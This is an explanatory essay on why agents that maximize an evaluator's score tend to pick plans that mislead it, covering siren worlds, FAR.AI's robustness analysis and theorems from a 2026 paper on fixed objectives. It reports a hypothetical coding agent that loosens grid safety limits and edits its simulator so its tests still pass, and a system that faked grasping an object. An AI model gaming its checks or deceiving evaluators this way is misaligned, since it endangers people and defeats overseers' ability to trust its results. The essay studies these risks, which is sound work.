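All these methods keep the output close to what the base policy produces, so they give up good new candidates along with bad ones. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a million attempts. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-1,000,000 would find a proof 63% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1% would return a correct proof in at most one of every 10,000 runs, however many candidates it drew, because its limit applies to correct proofs as well as harmful outputs.

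Caution and ensembles set no fixed limit on the search, but they can also penalize good answers that are unusual. A proof that uses an unusual idea may have unfamiliar features, which caution counts against it. If an ensemble uses its lowest score, a single reward model that wrongly scores the proof low can cause it to be rejected. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the chi-squared method for rejecting better responses that are only slightly unusual, but the paper's own penalty would also count against a very original one.

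Restraining the search loses little benefit when the base policy often produces good answers and the search only has to avoid the bad ones. It loses the most on problems that the base policy almost never solves, where a strong search would otherwise be most useful. Reducing the loss on those problems requires either a base policy that produces good answers more often or an evaluator reliable enough to need less restraint.

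## Is it a mistake to build an agent that maximizes an evaluator's score?

A restrained search still aims for the highest score it is allowed to reach. Some alignment researchers think this aim is itself the mistake, at least for a capable agent that chooses its own plans. They have argued this since at least 2014, and the argument has three premises:

1. A capable agent searches a vast space of plans.
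2. Some of these plans score highly because they mislead the evaluator.
3. The best misleading plans score higher than the best good ones.

If all three are true, an agent that always finds the highest-scoring plan will choose a misleading one.

The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Even if only one plan in 10⁵⁰ misleads the evaluator, 10⁵⁰ plans do. A search through a million random plans would almost certainly miss them all, but a search that finds the highest-scoring plan would find one of them.

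To see how a plan could mislead, suppose that developers want an agent to make diamonds, and consider three possible evaluators:

- A panel of people thinks about each plan for 5,000 years and estimates how many diamonds it will produce. Some plan may manipulate or confuse the people who study it until they write down a huge number.
- A model predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a program counts the diamonds. The top plan may pile up diamonds for that one date, exploit an error in the prediction, or make something else that the program counts as a diamond.
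- A network has learned the concept of a diamond from examples. The top plan may produce objects that fit the network's concept better than real diamonds do, like the patterns that a classifier labelled as baseballs.

This can happen even if the agent never tampers with the evaluator, which can be a formula that the agent applies to plans it is only imagining. A simpler goal, such as picking five flowers, doesn't help much, because the evaluator still has to recognize every way of appearing to pick them without doing so. A list of approved plans can't be fooled, but it limits the agent to plans its developers have already worked out.

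The third premise needs the most support. The number of diamonds the agent can really make limits a good plan's score, but a mistaken score may have no such limit. If scores can't go above 1, good plans may also reach the maximum, and the risk then depends on how many of the plans that score 1 are bad.

### Siren worlds

A thought experiment about "siren worlds" supports the third premise. In it, a malicious superintelligence can act only by designing possible future worlds, and human inspectors examine each design and decide whether to make it real. The superintelligence would design a world that looks irresistible in every way the inspectors might check, and hide terrible suffering where they won't look. Such a design probably exists, because a world is far more complicated than any inspection.

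The argument doesn't depend on the superintelligence. The same design is one of the possible worlds whether or not anyone set out to deceive, so a search for the world that best passes inspection could select it.

A "marketing world" is even more likely to win. Everything in it serves to impress the inspectors, though it need not hide any suffering. People in a happy world don't announce all day that they are happy in case someone is watching, so their world could score lower than one full of puppets that do. Adding another test changes which world wins, but the winner is still the world that best passes the tests.

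One proposed remedy is to search less. Suppose that one possible world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is misleading (a siren or marketing world). A billion random worlds would include about 1,000 acceptable ones, with a 0.1% chance of any misleading one. Ten trillion would include about ten misleading worlds, and one of them would probably score highest. Taking the first world that passes inspection would be safer still, with about a one-in-a-million chance that it is misleading.

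These figures are based on the assumptions that the worlds are random and that misleading ones are much rarer than acceptable ones. Critics pointed out that nobody had shown that misleading worlds are so rare. If a capable system proposes the worlds, the chance that one is misleading depends on how the system chooses them.

### Robustness may lag behind ability

The argument would be much weaker if evaluators became hard to fool as agents became more capable. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this may not happen. A system's average ability can improve while it still performs poorly on inputs chosen to make it fail.

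At the time, the best ordinary image classifiers were right on 91% of photographs in a standard test. A leading defended classifier could guarantee the right answer on only 54.6% when an attacker could make changes too small for a person to see. Making the classifier robust also reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Superhuman Go programs were vulnerable too, and *Beyond the Board* reports that later defenses did not fix this.

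Most proposals for aligning a powerful system rely on helper models to train or check it. FAR.AI's researchers asked whether the main system could exploit these helpers, and whether it would have an incentive to. They rated the risk as high when the helper is a reward model that supplies the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for fooling it. They rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, in which the main system only has to match human examples. They also warned that the main system need not be sophisticated to exploit a helper, since the methods that find adversarial inputs are often much simpler than the networks they fool.

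The researchers gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They gave a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. They counted it as solved if attackers could not cause a catastrophe in practice, even if attackers could still trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade.

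These numbers are subjective, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also gives reasons for hope. Once much of the economy depends on AI, companies will have more reason to pay for robustness, and AI systems may do part of the research on it. In cryptography, codes were once routinely broken, but the AES cipher, adopted in 2001, was still believed to be secure in practice when the paper was written. A similar shift in favor of defenders in machine learning could come too late for evaluators used to train the first transformative systems.

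### An agent that wants the diamonds

If no evaluator will be robust enough, one response is to stop building agents that aim for an evaluator's score and instead build agents that value the goal itself.

A mother who wants her son to work hard at school could raise him to want to do whatever she would rate as hard work, or to want to work hard. At first, he would behave the same way in either case. But a son who wants high ratings might notice that she rates him higher when he spends time near a teacher she finds attractive. If he became clever enough, he might find a speech that would persuade her of anything. A son who wants to work hard would have no reason to give that speech, because giving it isn't hard work.

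In the same way, an agent that values diamonds would reject a plan to convince itself that it has diamonds, because it would predict that the plan would produce no diamonds. It has no reason to look for plans that fool it.

An agent can use an evaluator to compare plans without making a high score its goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend Saturday and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator sensibly. But if their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, a plan that earned the top rating by distorting their judgment would count as a success.

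Developers could still use an evaluator in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earned a reward, but it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants rewards. Suppose an evaluator would give counterfeiting money a high score, but the agent never tries it during training. Then the evaluator never rewards counterfeiting, so the agent may never learn to value it.

Critics of this view answer that training can teach an agent to generalize from the evaluator's biases. If the evaluator slightly overvalues blue diamonds, the agent may learn to value blueness, and may paint its diamonds if it later finds a bucket of blue paint. The experiments with empty answers partly support the first view, since the model learned to exploit the judge only after producing those answers itself. But that model was small, and a more capable one might generalize from a bias to new ways of exploiting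 it.

An agent with good values can still be wrong about the world. The hardworking son might read a little neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. That would be a terrible mistake, but he wouldn't have been searching for one. The argument for giving agents their own values is that they would make such mistakes less often than an agent that benefits from finding them.

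### Slightly wrong values

The main objection is that developers would have to instill the right value, which may be as hard as building a robust evaluator. Suppose they reward an agent for making pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures too. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent stones and fill the world with quartz. In either case, the agent would consider its plan excellent and wouldn't think it had fooled anyone, but it would have searched for an outcome that fits its own value and not the developers'.

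Defenders of the proposal reply that values don't have to be perfect. One person may prefer white diamonds and another pink ones, but both would make diamonds if they had the power. An agent that lost one useful habit, such as checking whether a plan could easily include more diamonds, would probably make fewer diamonds rather than none. By contrast, an exhaustive search for the highest score fails if the evaluator absurdly overrates a single plan.

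This reply works better when an agent lacks a habit than when it values the wrong thing. An agent that values quartz as much as diamonds will make quartz if quartz is easier to make, and greater ability will only help it make more. The comparison is also uneven if the agent's values can be imperfect but the evaluator has to be perfect. An evaluator only has to be robust enough that the agent can't find its remaining errors.

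Even an agent that values diamonds may end up testing the limits of its own concept of a diamond. Suppose it finds a way to make diamonds with slightly less energy by allowing more impurities. Across thousands of factories, a saving of 0.001% would matter, so the agent has a reason to ask how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The search for methods that use less energy then leads toward borderline cases, where a small error in the concept matters most. Unlike an agent that only wants a high score, this agent has a reason to get the answer right by its own standard, but that standard may not match the developers'.

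Neither side showed that its preferred design would have smaller errors in practice. The size of the errors matters more than whether they are in an evaluator or a value. The stronger argument for values is that an agent that wants diamonds could help its developers find mistakes in its reasoning about diamonds, while an agent that wants a high score would have an incentive not to report the evaluator's mistakes.

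### Where the plans come from

Real agents don't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A person going to the shops may think of two or three routes, and an agent could choose among a handful of plans. Critics replied that the question then becomes how the agent came up with those few. Useful plans aren't random, so some earlier process must have selected them. If a consultant picks three proposals from a million for how much they would please the client, the client gets little protection from comparing only three.

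A handful of plans is safer if the process that generates them rarely produces misleading ones. Searching all possible images for the one a face classifier scores highest may produce an image that doesn't look like a face. Instead, one could draw 10,000 images from a model trained on photographs of faces and keep the five with the highest scores. One participant in the debate expected those five to be recognizable faces, because the image model turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture. As in any best-of-n search, this works only while images that fool the classifier are too rare to appear in the sample.

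Sampling from likely candidates can itself be described as a kind of maximization. Let P₀ be the base policy, and choose the distribution P that maximizes

λ · (average score under P) − KL(P‖P₀)

The solution makes the probability of each candidate proportional to

P₀(candidate) · e^(λ · score)

which is the weighting that soft best-of-n approximates. This maximizes over distributions, so it returns a random draw and not the single candidate with the highest score. As λ grows, the draw approaches the highest-scoring candidate that the base policy can produce, however rarely it produces it. Replacing strict maximization with weighted sampling therefore helps only if λ is small enough.

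### Would a sensible agent avoid such a search?

An agent can evaluate its method of choosing plans as well as the plans themselves. For example, it can ask what would happen if it generated every possible plan and took the one with the highest score. An agent that understands the optimizer's curse would predict that this method will give it a plan with a misleadingly high score. If it wants diamonds, it has a reason to use a different method.

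Critics agreed that such a search would be foolish but asked how an agent could avoid it. An agent that could recognize every misleading plan would already have solved much of the problem. Skipping plans to save time doesn't help, since there is no reason to expect the skipped plans to be the misleading ones.

Human behavior gives both sides some support. People don't search through every possible thought, and most live without fatally deceiving themselves. But they also fall for scams and join cults. Defenders of the proposal attributed most of these failures to other people who work hard to persuade them. Critics answered that some people reach disastrous beliefs while honestly trying to answer hard questions, so even a limited search can find ideas that mislead the searcher. A very capable agent might consider as many ideas as a whole society does.

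Competition could also push developers toward maximizing agents. If searching harder usually gives better results, a cautious agent may lose to one that maximizes. Those who consider maximizing a mistake replied that a maximizer wastes effort, because it has to protect its evaluator against plans that its own search favors. This argument is convincing for a search over all possible plans, but less so for a moderately stronger search, which often improves results, as best-of-n does in many experiments.

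### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state a version of the argument mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about people's preferences a score must contain before a powerful agent can safely maximize it.

In this model, a designer fixes a score for every possible outcome. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score. The score depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it, which is what "consequentialist" means here. The true value of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

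Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is the best average true value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably just fall over. The second is the average true value when a fully informed agent maximizes a score unrelated to those preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a score might rearrange the world into something useless to people. They assume that the second baseline is much lower than the first. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V between the two.

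The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about. The theorem uses expected attainability, which is the average of this probability over the environments that might be the real one. If an agent could guarantee an outcome in one environment in ten and never reach it in the others, the outcome's expected attainability would be 10%.

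Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. Let q be the average true value from maximizing an unrelated score, plus half the standard deviation of that value. If the agent's average true value is at least V, then

information in the score ≥ (1/p) · D(V‖q)

where D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V and q:

D(V‖q) = V · log(V/q) + (1 − V) · log((1 − V)/(1 − q))

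The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The required information grows when good outcomes are rare (small q) and when the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable (small p).

### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Outcomes are either safe, with a true value of 1, or unsafe, with a true value of 0. Every outcome has the same small probability of being safe and another small probability of being attainable, and all of these events are independent. Most policies nevertheless lead to safe outcomes, so a randomly chosen policy is usually harmless. But an agent that maximizes an unrelated score ends up with an attainable outcome that has only the same small chance of being safe as any other.

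Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable. This is equivalent to dealing all the outcomes at random into a million groups, then picking one group at random and making only its outcomes attainable. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group.

The designer must set the scores before anyone knows which group the agent will face. For the agent to reach a safe outcome 90% of the time, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in about 90% of the groups. Without information about which outcomes are safe, it would be safe in only 0.1% of them. Raising that share to 90% takes at least D(0.9‖0.001), or about 8.5 bits, per group. Since the safety of outcomes in one group gives no information about another, the total for the million groups is at least about 8.5 million bits.

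| Share of outcomes that are attainable | Minimum information in the score |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 megabyte |
| One in a billion | About 1 gigabyte |
| One in a trillion | About 1 terabyte |

A person's choice between two given outcomes gives at most one bit of information, so specifying even the megabyte would take at least 8.5 million choices. The score is in effect a plan for a million situations, only one of which will occur.

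The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It scores higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its score but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Developers could add a rule against either trick once they knew about it, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

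Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for this agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This probably overstates what the theorem requires, because the bound depends on how much information it takes to single out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, singling one out takes only about ten bits. The total for the plan would reach millions of terabytes only if safe outcomes or attainable ones were extraordinarily rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are for a real agent.

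### Testing the assumptions

In the main theorem, a designer who learns that one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. But real evaluators generalize, so someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

A second theorem allows a limited kind of generalization. Outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group are equally good, but different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the highest expected attainability of any group, which is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

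How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable in the same environments. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in 1,000. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. If they are always attainable together or not at all, the factor stays at 1,000. Marklund and colleagues use the second assumption to argue that generalization is unlikely to solve the problem, but that assumption is extreme. A grid can run safely through a year in many ways, and an agent that can't bring about one of them may well be able to bring about another.

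The theorems also assume that good outcomes are no more or less likely to be attainable than bad ones, and that the designer gains no separate information about the environment. Both assumptions can fail in practice. For example, engineers have built electricity grids so that safe operation is easy to achieve, and they know a great deal about how a grid behaves, which would let them concentrate on the situations that are likely to arise.

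The theorems don't cover a score that also depends on actions. For example, developers could forbid an agent from editing its own simulator, whatever the result. But a powerful agent may find a permitted action with the same effect, so a system the theorems don't cover can still be unsafe.

Under these conditions, the theorems apply equally to an evaluator's score and to a value that the agent holds as its own, because they depend on the agent having a fixed ranking of outcomes and maximizing it exactly. This supports the critics who said that slightly wrong values face the same selection pressure. It doesn't refute the proposal to give agents values of their own, because its defenders don't expect such agents to maximize over every possible outcome.

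The paper's abstract states that the results apply to any objective that current AI companies produce. In the conclusion, Marklund and colleagues are more careful about the systems themselves. They note that companies often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy a model with fixed weights, which isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They leave open whether such a model might behave as if it were.

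### Limited optimization can beat none

The paper's third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimize less strongly. It starts from the set of policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. The agent chooses among them by weighting each one by e^(λ · expected score), so λ measures how hard it optimizes.

Marklund and colleagues proved that if some of these policies are really better than others in at least some cases, then for any information budget above zero, there is a score within that budget and a λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than an uninformed policy. A little information can therefore help an agent choose among reasonable options even when it is far too little to make maximization safe.

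For example, suppose half of the starting policies have a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0, and nearly all the rest have a true value of 0.7 and a score of 1. One in a million is a disaster with a true value of −1 and a score of 10.

| λ | Chance of choosing a disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A moderate λ of 0.8 gives a slightly better average result than no optimization, but its 0.2% chance of disaster might already be unacceptable. At λ = 2, disaster is almost certain.

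The theorem proves only that a suitable score and λ exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, an estimate of how large the gain will be, or a test of whether a developer's existing evaluator would work. It does show that a score can be useful even if it is too crude for a maximizer to use safely.

### Checking with people

The case against exact maximizers is strong. If an evaluator scores even one misleading plan above every good one, an exact maximizer will choose a misleading plan, however rare such plans are. Whether a system that searches less will choose one depends on how often its planner produces them and how strongly the system favors high scores.

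A designer who gives feedback after the agent has learned about its environment may also need to supply far less information. In the simple case, the fixed score needed 8.5 million bits because the designer had to prepare for a million groups of outcomes. Suppose instead that the agent proposes attainable outcomes one at a time until a person approves one. Since one outcome in 1,000 is safe, a person who always judges correctly would examine about 1,000 proposals on average, whether one outcome in a million is attainable or one in a trillion.

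Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continued learning to reduce the risk. A person can correct the agent as it acts, and the agent can ask about outcomes when it is unsure. FAR.AI's researchers note that an evaluator trained during the run may recover, but the main system may exploit it faster than people can correct it. People can also be fooled. The researchers mention a system that learned to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so.

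As with any evaluator that accepts or rejects, the person's error rate matters most when good proposals are rare. Suppose only one proposal in 1,000 is safe. If the person approved every safe proposal and 1% of the unsafe ones, about 91% of approved proposals would be unsafe. To reduce that to about 0.1%, the person would have to approve no more than one in a million unsafe proposals. If the agent proposed safe outcomes half the time, the person could approve one in 1,000 unsafe proposals and reach the same 0.1%. An agent that chose proposals for their chance of approval would make the person's task harder, because it would look for the unsafe proposals that the person is most likely to approve.
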